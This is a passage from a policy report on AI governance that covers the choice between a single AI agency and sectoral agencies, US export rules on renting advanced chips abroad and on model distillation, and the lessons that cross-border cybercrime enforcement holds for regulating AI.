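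The study acknowledges that documented cases are still scarce, as one would expect while the high-risk duties are postponed, and that courts may reject some of the arguments it describes. It also accepts that loopholes may be unavoidable in written law and sometimes lead to useful inventions. The study is a good guide to where regulators should look, but it can't predict how often companies will try to exploit these loopholes.

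### One AI agency or several

One proposed solution is a single agency for AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September.

The best evidence for a single agency comes from fields where responsibility is badly divided. Fifteen US federal agencies share responsibility for food safety. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that this led to "inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination, and inefficient use of resources", as Freeman and Rossi report. Lee (2019) argues that narrow missions can reduce agencies' internal costs but create regulatory gaps, and that a conglomerate agency is sometimes better. An AI agency could also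 pool scarce, expensive engineers, so that each regulator would not have to hire its own.

Freeman and Rossi doubt that agency mergers deliver what their supporters expect. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined functions spread over more than forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over responsibility for drug enforcement continued, and auditors warned in 2009 that the arrangement could lead to duplicate investigations and endanger officers. A merger can turn a dispute between agencies into one between departments of the same agency. Mergers are also politically difficult, and Congress left the food agencies separate when it reformed food safety law in 2011.

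An AI agency would also need specialists in psychiatry, braking systems and consumer credit, or would have to consult the agencies that employ them. Its mandate would depend on a legal definition of AI, so companies could argue that their products were not AI, as in the first tier of avoision. The FDA, by contrast, can regulate a dangerous medical program whether or not it uses AI.

The alternative is to keep the sectoral agencies and make them work together. Freeman and Rossi describe tools that range from informal consultation to joint rules. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases from cars, which created a potential overlap with NHTSA's power over fuel economy. The two agencies issued joint standards in 2010, so manufacturers did not have to meet conflicting ones. Consultation can also be compulsory. US agencies must consult wildlife officials before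 major actions that could threaten protected species, and in practice the officials' advice can work almost like a veto. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) suggests that more overlap might have been better for banking than more coordination, because it would stop banks from choosing the weakest supervisor.

None of this evidence comes from AI, but it favours dividing oversight between a central body and specialist agencies. The central body is best placed to test general-purpose models and set rules for their developers, because no sectoral agency covers the model as a whole. Specialist agencies are better at judging what happens when someone uses a model to treat a patient or drive a car. The EU already divides the work roughly this way.

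Agencies cannot gain a power by coordinating if none of them has it. Even if the FDA and FTC met every week to discuss companion chatbots, neither could require a clinical trial of a chatbot that was not legally a medical device. Congress would have to give one of them that power or create an agency that had it.

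## Renting chips and model access across borders

Until November 2026, US export law controlled where suppliers could ship advanced chips but mostly did not restrict who used them over a network after delivery. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best processors could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, as ByteDance planned to do. Lawyers use the term "remote access" for using chips without possessing them, often from another country.

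### Why renting a chip was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Similarly, BIS did not consider it an export when a company let foreigners run a program on its American server, provided they could not download the program or obtain its code.

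The opinion probably mattered little while most customers rented servers to host websites or run payrolls. But an AI developer can also rent machines for the several months of calculations it needs, then keep the trained model.

BIS did tighten the rules on shipping in November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig notes, when it began to require licences for deliveries to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A typical rental involved no such delivery:

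1. A chip maker or server company sold the chips to a data-centre owner in, say, Malaysia. The owner was not Chinese, so the sale needed no licence.
2. A Chinese company leased the data centre's capacity.
3. Its engineers sent over their code and training data, and the chips in Malaysia did the calculations.
4. The company copied the trained model back to China as a file.

The Biden administration tried to control more of this chain with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for exporting certain models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

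Chinese law also bars Chinese technology companies from sending private data out of the country, so they must customise models on local clients' data in China, industry insiders told the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*).

### Lawful rentals, hidden owners and smuggling

Leasing chips from a non-Chinese owner was generally lawful. A data-centre operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that the business was "all legally compliant". In May 2026 BIS told genuine data-centre operators who followed the export rules that they did not have to stop using chips they already had.

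The original sale of the chips did need a licence if the data centre's owner had a Chinese parent company, even when the chips stayed in Malaysia. Anyone who concealed the parent to avoid the licence requirement was evading the law.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell who owns a company. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, as a Singapore company, while *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as Chinese. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips on.

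Smugglers bring the chips themselves into China. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on financing documents that seemed to show Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The US does not allow sales of these chips to China without a licence. The servers belonged to a company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

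Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with the servers' owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence, and the documents did not show how the drinks company got the servers. The documents are stronger evidence that restricted chips were available to rent in China than that Moonshot rented them or that someone smuggled them in.

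The price in the documents helps explain why companies look abroad. The contract was worth 432 million yuan, or about $65 million, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% more than the going US rate. At that rate, the same servers would have cost about $14 million. If the premium is typical, the export controls have made the best chips scarce in China without keeping them out. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of them.

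### The evidence on offshore training

Much of what is publicly known about training abroad comes from anonymous sources. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. The sources said such training had risen steadily since April of that year, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

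The newspaper's unnamed sources said DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the US banned their export. The Information later reported, also citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, which suggests it did not rely on that stockpile alone.

Data-centre growth is easier to observe. The Financial Times reports that Chinese demand has fuelled a boom in Malaysia and Singapore. By August 2026, Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). But a new data centre is not evidence of a training run, because Chinese companies also use these sites to serve customers outside China. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips better indicate how large a single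 rental can be.

The most serious public accusation came on 22 July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had obtained servers containing GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line. Moonshot had released its strongest model, Kimi K3, the week before. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com.

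Kratsios's sentence contains two allegations with different legal consequences. Supplying the servers to Moonshot would have required a licence, wherever the servers were. Using someone else's chips in Thailand would generally have been lawful in July, under the position BIS had held since 2009. The phrase "likely to train" suggests that Kratsios was inferring what Moonshot did with the chips.

In early November, Chinese companies feared that Washington would soon stop them from renting chips abroad. A scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had drawn attention to chip diversion, and Huang soon resigned. Three unnamed people told reporters that the companies were trying to rent more capacity before Washington acted, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). Some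 had contacted data centres about reserving it, and a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to do so. The article appeared on 12 November, four days before the US announced its new rule.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule took effect on the day it was published, without the usual prior notice and comment. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI. According to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Executive Order 14434 changed the name. The rule still covers the same kinds of chips, and it applies whether or not a model is smarter than people.

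Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so a supplier can't avoid the duty by not asking.

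The ultimate-parent test applies to a Chinese company even if it signs the lease through a subsidiary in Singapore. Suppliers and data centres must check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control. Computing power counts as "significant" above 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as one system.

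The new licence requirement still depends on somebody moving a chip or changing its use. BIS has not declared that renting out a chip is an export. US export regulations already treated a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer that could need a licence. A Malaysian owner that bought chips to serve local banks and later leases them to Alibaba would therefore need a licence if the lease exceeded the threshold. Morrison Foerster point out that the requirement applies even to an owner that took no part in the original export.

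Export rules can also cover foreign-made servers. The rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this exemption does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows that a covered chip is going to a prohibited use.

A separate part of the rule restricts the first step of the rental chain by requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The Commerce Department requires this because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

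Data centres that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A Chinese company that had only reserved capacity by the publication date would apparently get no grace period, so the rush in early November may have achieved little.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider each licence application case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Since January 2026, BIS has taken the same approach to some direct sales to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. How much offshore training continues will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

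### How much training the threshold allows

A data centre reaches the threshold of 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP) with about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its B200s. The H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). The B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 2,250 trillion, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

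The 32 servers in the disputed Moonshot contract would normally hold 256 chips in all. That is a small cluster by the standards of leading developers, but it cost about $65 million to rent at Chinese prices.

The same score gives an estimate of how much training a tenant could do. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of their top speed:

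7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18 + 6</sup> = 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is about a quarter of the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed. The table compares a tenant at the threshold with ByteDance's planned cluster, assuming all its chips perform like B200s.

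| Rented chips | Total TPP | 90 days of training, 16-bit | 90 days of training, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 760 H100s or 330 B200s | 12 million | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwells | 1.3 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The threshold limits how fast a tenant can train but not how much it can train in total. A company that stayed just below it could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about thirteen months with 16-bit numbers, or half that time with 8-bit numbers. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which California's law on frontier models applies, would take more than five years even with 8-bit numbers, which is too long for any company competing at the frontier.

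A tenant below the threshold could still train a capable model or adapt an existing one. DeepSeek reported training V3, a 2024 model that is now old, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. A cluster of 760 H100s could provide that many chip-hours in about five months.

The 90-day grace period allows far more training than the threshold does. ByteDance's planned cluster would exceed the threshold about a hundredfold. If the cluster was already running at full size on 19 November, it could perform at least 25 times the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> operations before the grace period ended. That may be enough to finish a training run already under way.

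### What the rule leaves out

Chinese companies can still rent chips in amounts below the threshold, including at more than one site. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres but counts unconnected sites separately. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so unconnected sites are more useful for running finished models or separate experiments than for training one model across them.

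The rule is also unclear about whether the limit applies to each Chinese tenant in a data centre or to all of them together. BIS's explanation refers in some places to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If the limit applies to each tenant, a large data centre could serve dozens of Chinese companies without a licence, whereas a combined limit would be 760 H100s for the whole site. Morrison Foerster says the industry should consider commenting on the threshold and the way it aggregates capacity.

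The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. But ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also builds language models, and it could use the same chips for both. A data-centre owner would need to see what its tenant was running to know which rules applied.

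A company that has really left China may also fall outside the rule. Manus is now independent again in Singapore, and whether it could rent freely would depend on who owns it, which was still unsettled in September 2026. The test works well for an Alibaba subsidiary, whose parent is obvious, but less well for a start-up with founders in one country, investors in another and a registered office in a third.

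Data centres in the United States seem to be outside the rule too. The licence duty applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and none of these happens to a chip that stays in Virginia. A Chinese company that rents the chip over the internet would apparently still benefit from the 2009 opinion. American cloud companies are within the US government's reach, so this gap would be easier to close than one in Malaysia.

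Enforcing the rule abroad is also difficult, because BIS cannot enter a building in Johor without Malaysia's consent and the owner already has the chips. The main sanction for a data centre that ignores the rule is losing access to future American chips. That is a strong threat to a company that plans to expand, but a weaker one to an owner content to run its existing chips until they wear out. Checks on customers and on the location of chips, which a later section examines, are meant to find such owners.

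### Objections and the Remote Access Security Act

The way the US government made the rule has also drawn criticism. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web. The agency with the most experience of export controls may therefore have had less influence over the details, though this is not evidence that the rule is bad.

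The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements for remote access by Chinese companies were legal. A data-centre owner that relied on the 2009 opinion could now worry about penalties for leases it believed were lawful. Companies that use lawful arbitrage always risk a change in the law, but governments normally make such changes only for the future.

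Compliance will also cost data-centre owners money. In August, Wang (2026) warned in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that such restrictions could raise compliance requirements for cloud providers and data centres in South-East Asia. An owner that used to check whether a tenant could pay now has to trace who ultimately controls the tenant, and keep checking as its customers change.

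The five countries subject to the new licence requirement have grounds to complain. A Malaysian company has to apply for a licence to install chips that an American competitor can install in the same country after some paperwork. The exemption makes sense if American companies are less likely to divert chips, but it also gives them an advantage in a growing market. Thailand is a US treaty ally, and Singapore is a close security partner. The new rule covers far fewer countries than the AI Diffusion Rule did, so the protests may be smaller. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

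Some in the industry reject the whole approach. In July, Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the US should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in that argument. A more general worry is that restrictions push Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. They were already doing so in 2025 to run finished models, according to the Financial Times, but most still preferred Nvidia's chips for training. The rule therefore restricts training, for which Chinese companies had the weakest substitutes.

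Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control how foreigners use American technology over a network, in addition to its power over exports. BIS could then regulate chip rentals without having to identify a shipment or transfer, even if the chips never leave the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate.

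The November rule does part of what the bill would do, but it rests on an interpretation of export law that a later administration could reverse, just as the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. A statute would be harder to undo. It would also make it harder for a data-centre owner to argue in court that BIS had stretched its power over goods to cover services.

### Access to the models themselves

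A company can also benefit from foreign chips without renting them, by paying to use a model that runs on them. Under BIS's traditional view of hosted software, an American company does not export anything when its model answers a foreign user's questions. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for several weeks in June 2026, but otherwise the developers' own terms of service have been the main barrier to Chinese users.

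OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. A ban based on the user's location does not cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so in September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where its models are unavailable, such as China. This ownership test resembles the ultimate-parent test in US export law, except that Anthropic enforces it by closing accounts.

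Such a ban depends on knowing who the customer is. A user can hide their location with a VPN. An intermediary can also buy access in one country and resell it in another, in which case the developer sees the intermediary's name, payment details and IP address, and may never learn who is using the model.

Developers worry most about rivals that use these accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The rival sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without ever obtaining the stronger model's weights. Distillation is also a normal way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

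In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, and said that commercial resellers had supplied some of the access. Anthropic is well placed to count suspicious accounts from its own records, but outsiders have less evidence for judging whether it correctly identified who was behind them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors.

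In July, the science adviser Kratsios made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, alleging that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 through a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. But he presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 appeared, and the US restrictions had blocked it for part of that period. The short interval makes heavy use of Fable less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a developer can distil another model late in training.

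According to *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026), Chinese officials and state-backed media see the accusations as part of an American effort to contain China's open-weight AI. China is therefore unlikely to help Anthropic enforce its terms of service. Anthropic can close an account within minutes, but it would find it very hard to recover damages from a company in Beijing.

It also could not recover what the other model had learned. K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. If Moonshot did copy some of Fable 5's abilities, people whom Anthropic refuses to serve can now use those abilities without an Anthropic account.

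## What cybercrime shows about cross-border enforcement

Police have chased hackers across borders for decades. A hacker, like an AI company, can affect people in a country without going there. AI rules are too new to have much of a record, but researchers have counted cyberattacks for more than twenty years, so they can compare places that cooperated and places that did not.

### One crime in four countries

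Suppose a Russian citizen in Moscow uses a rented server in Virginia to lock the files of a hospital in Lyon, then turns the ransom into cash through a company in Dubai. French law covers the attack because it harmed a hospital in France. But on their own, the French police can only interview the hospital's staff and copy data from its computers. They need American help to get the server's records and Emirati help to freeze the money. Only Russia can arrest the man, and its constitution forbids extraditing its citizens.

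Even if the US and the Emirates cooperate fully, the man stays free and can rent another server. Often the police don't know which country to ask. The EU's cybersecurity agency found that 34% of the threats in its 2024 survey could not be attributed to any person, company or group (Bartoli, 2025, *Cybersecurity and the Fight against Cybercrime*).

### The Love Bug and dual criminality

In May 2000 an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" spread around the world from the Philippines. Anyone who opened the attachment released a virus that overwrote their files and sent the same email to everyone in their address book. The virus infected millions of computers within days. Investigators traced it to a flat in Manila and to Onel de Guzman, a computing student.

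The Philippines had no law against releasing a virus. Prosecutors tried to use a law on credit card fraud, but dropped the case in August. The country had made hacking a crime in June, but the new law didn't cover what was done in May. The US could not extradite de Guzman either, because extradition required the conduct to be a crime in both countries. In 2020 he admitted to a journalist that he had written the virus.

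When a state searches a home for a foreign government, it uses its own powers of force, and most states refuse to do so over conduct that their own law allows. Lawyers call this requirement dual criminality. Without it, a government that bans blasphemy could get the French police to search a blogger's flat. But the rule also means that a gap in one country's law can protect someone who harms people in other countries.

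Gaps between countries' laws have narrowed for hacking. Wang (2024), in *Global (re-)framing of cybercrime*, counts 156 countries with cybercrime laws and eight regional treaties, all of which cover unauthorised access, malicious software and attacks that overload a website. The treaties differ much more on ordinary crimes committed with a computer. The agreement among former Soviet states, for example, does not require members to outlaw online fraud. Laws can differ even between members of the same treaty. The US punishes people who exceed their authorised access to a computer to obtain information, but the UK does not treat that as illegal access.

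### How a request for evidence proceeds

To get the records of the server in Virginia, the French authorities would normally use mutual legal assistance, the formal system by which states collect evidence for each other:

1. A French judge or prosecutor writes a request that describes the crime and the records needed.
2. The French justice ministry checks the request and sends it, with a translation, to the US Department of Justice.
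3. The department checks that it satisfies the treaty and US law, and may send it back for more detail.
4. An American prosecutor asks a court to order the hosting company to produce the records.
5. The records return to France through the same two ministries.

The request can stall at any of these steps. French investigators may not know enough to meet the American standard for reading someone's messages, and the hosting company may delete its logs while the ministries correspond. A 2014 review by the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found that replies normally took six to 24 months.

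The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2001, is meant to speed this up. Its members must outlaw a common list of acts, so fewer requests fail for lack of dual criminality. They must also run 24-hour contact points, through which investigators can ask another country to preserve data before it is deleted. Investigators still need to make a further request to see the data.

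The convention had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). A newer protocol would let investigators ask foreign companies directly for a customer's details. It needs five ratifications to take effect. Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it, and another 48 countries had signed but not ratified it.

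Countries can also join the convention while reserving the right not to apply parts of it. Germany may refuse to preserve data when a request fails the dual-criminality test, according to its reservation, published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

Procedures for cooperation do not help when a government does not want to cooperate. Russia refused to join the Budapest Convention because one article lets investigators obtain some data stored abroad without asking the other government. Bartoli writes that some criminal groups work from states that routinely turn down requests for cooperation, often for geopolitical reasons. Bartoli sees sanctions as an easier response in such cases, since a government can impose them alone and a trial without the defendant would rarely lead to punishment.

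### Attacks in 106 countries

In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) tested whether the Budapest Convention deterred attackers. They used records of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops responding. The records covered 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. The convention took effect in 23 of those countries, on different dates.

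The staggered dates allowed the researchers to compare changes in countries that had begun enforcing the convention with changes in countries that had not. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each country and day:

ln(victims per internet host) = *β* × enforcement + country + day + trend + other factors

An internet host is a computer connected to the internet. Enforcement equals 1 once the convention is in force in the country and 0 before. The country term removes lasting differences between countries, the day term removes worldwide surges, and the trend removes steady growth or decline in each country. The other factors include national cybercrime laws, income, unemployment and the quality of government. The effect of enforcement is e<sup>*β*</sup> − 1, so a *β* of −0.171 means about 16% fewer victims.

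Enforcement reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. The table shows how the estimate changes with the comparison used. Its percentages are converted from the coefficients in the paper's appendices.

| Comparison | Change in victims |
|---|---|
| Only the countries that enforced the convention at some point | −16% |
| Only Council of Europe members | −13% |
| Countries that began in 2006, against countries that never did | −44% |
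| First year of enforcement, against no enforcement | −19% |
| Fourth year of enforcement, against no enforcement | −67% |

The estimated effect is consistent in direction but varies in size. Only the earliest members had reached a fourth year by 2008, so the largest estimate depends on few countries. When Hui and colleagues split the effect by calendar year, enforcement was associated with 28% more victims in 2004 and no clear change in 2005, and the reduction appeared only from 2006. Deterrence may take time to build up, or something else may have changed in those countries.

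The most useful finding for AI policy is that countries that enforced the convention without reservations had up to 68.7% fewer attacks, while countries with reservations had no decline. Twelve of the 23 countries had made reservations, according to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hui works. Attacks were higher in countries that had made a reservation about preserving data for other countries. Attackers may therefore care more about whether police will share evidence than about whether their conduct is illegal. But the two groups had only about a dozen countries each and may have differed in other ways.

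Attacks also seem to have moved to countries outside the convention. Among these countries, those whose networks had more connections to enforcing countries suffered more attacks, while among enforcing countries, such connections were associated with fewer attacks. Hui and colleagues interpret this as displacement. Attackers could choose victims in countries that were less likely to pursue them, without having to relocate.

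Displacement can also inflate the main estimate. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 attacks, and ten of them move from the first to the second when the first starts enforcing. The first now has 90 attacks and the second 110, so the enforcing country appears to have 18% fewer, although the total is still 200 and leakage is 100%. The distortion in the study was probably smaller, because the displaced attacks could spread over 83 other countries. Still, the study is better evidence that members protected themselves than that attacks fell worldwide.

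The study has other limits. Its data include only attacks that used random false source addresses, and it measures when the treaty took effect, not how many people the police arrested. Hui and colleagues quote posts from a hacker forum to show that attackers pay attention to the law. In 2011, one user explained dual criminality by recalling "some dude in the Philippines" whom the US could not prosecute. Another thought it "impossible for the police to do anything about it so far overseas". These posts are only a selection, so they don't show how many attackers thought this way.

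### Hosts that shelter criminals

Some hosting companies specialise in customers whom other hosts would drop. They advertise themselves as "bulletproof" because they ignore victims' complaints and legal papers, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Several governments have sanctioned such companies, which freezes their assets and forbids local firms to deal with them.

The hosts have often changed names. In 2025 the EU sanctioned the two brothers behind Stark Industries. News reports had alerted the brothers to the sanctions about 12 days earlier, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025), which relays research by the security firm Recorded Future. They moved much of Stark's network to a new company in Moldova, and Stark took a new name under the control of a Dutch company.

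The US sanctioned another host, Aeza Group, on 1 July 2025. The security firm Silent Push then saw Aeza's infrastructure move to a different network. In November the US and UK sanctioned Hypercore, a British company they described as a front for Aeza. On the same day they and Australia sanctioned Media Land, which had served the ransomware groups LockBit and Black Basta, according to Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*. Two months later, Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* examined a week of internet traffic and reported that the host was still active.

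These security firms sell protection against such hosts, so they have a reason to stress that the threat persists. A host that still runs may also have lost customers or paid more for its connections, and none of these reports measures those effects. Still, a company's owners can easily escape a sanction that names it if they can register another company in a week.

### What police takedowns achieved

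Police have also seized criminal services directly, and the results are easier to count. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff et al., 2025) studied a campaign against "booters", websites that carry out DDoS attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters. That took about half of all working booters offline.

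Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually at an address almost identical to the old one. The new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits. The other 23 never returned, and some operators tried to sell their software or looked for programming jobs.

The researchers used four separate counts of weekly attacks to see whether the seizures protected victims.

| Source of the count | Before the seizures | After | Fall |
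|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% |
| AmpPot, another network of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| Netscout, a security firm (the type of attack most linked to booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% |
| Totals that booters publish about themselves | 55 million | 45 million | 18% |

Vu and colleagues put the overall reduction at 20–40%. It lasted about six weeks at most. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the reduction.

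The market recovered without most of its old leaders. Most of the replacements were new, smaller booters. The two largest surviving booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks booters reported, did not absorb the lost customers. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited one seized site also visited another, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

Police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. All 11 booters behind them returned, half within 42 hours, and the seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks. The operators seem to have learned from the 2022 seizures to avoid US companies, because the FBI can easily take addresses registered there. US companies had registered 88% of the addresses seized in 2022 but only 69% of those seized in 2023. The second group had only 13 addresses, so the drop could be chance.

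Britain got a longer effect from a cheaper measure aimed at customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, its National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for DDoS services that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. The agency needed no foreign government's help because it was addressing people in Britain.

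Police can also make customers doubt that they will get what they pay for. In an online experiment, *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) found that blocking some deliveries made a market less efficient and cut sellers' earnings. During the 2022 campaign, the British agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded after about a week.

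### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia began the push for a worldwide alternative to the Budapest Convention, and the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty in December 2024. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it, including Britain, Canada and two-thirds of EU members (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The US has not signed. The treaty stays open for signature until the end of December 2026, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office.

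The convention is not yet in force, because it needs 40 ratifications and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the conditions each country attached. Qatar rejected three articles, including one that requires countries to outlaw sharing intimate images without consent. A country investigating fake nudes could therefore still face the dual-criminality problem in Qatar. Vietnam will use the treaty for extradition only with countries that do the same. Russia also planned to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

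Human rights groups object mainly to how much evidence the treaty lets governments request. Walker and Oliveira (2024) write in *The final call* that countries wanted a wide scope for collecting data and got it. The duty to share electronic evidence extends to any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and each government sets its own sentences. A government that jails its critics for five years could therefore ask another country for a critic's emails.

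A country that receives a request may refuse it if it has good reason to think the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. Iran forced votes on removing some of the human rights safeguards and lost every vote. But refusal is optional, so these safeguards offer little protection when both governments dislike the same critic.

Some governments already want to add crimes to the UN Cybercrime Convention. China has proposed outlawing the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and Russia's longer list includes the criminal use of AI, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The paper argues that the treaty already covers hacking and fraud whether or not the criminal uses AI, and that governments should show what existing law misses before adding crimes. The EU and Britain have asked for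 a similar test. Such a test is sensible because a vague crime of spreading falsehoods with AI would give governments another ground for requesting their critics' data.

### AI in cross-border crime

Existing law does not cover some AI crimes. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an operation across 19 countries against people involved with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. Police had faced the same obstacle with the Love Bug, but this time they could make arrests in countries that had suitable laws.

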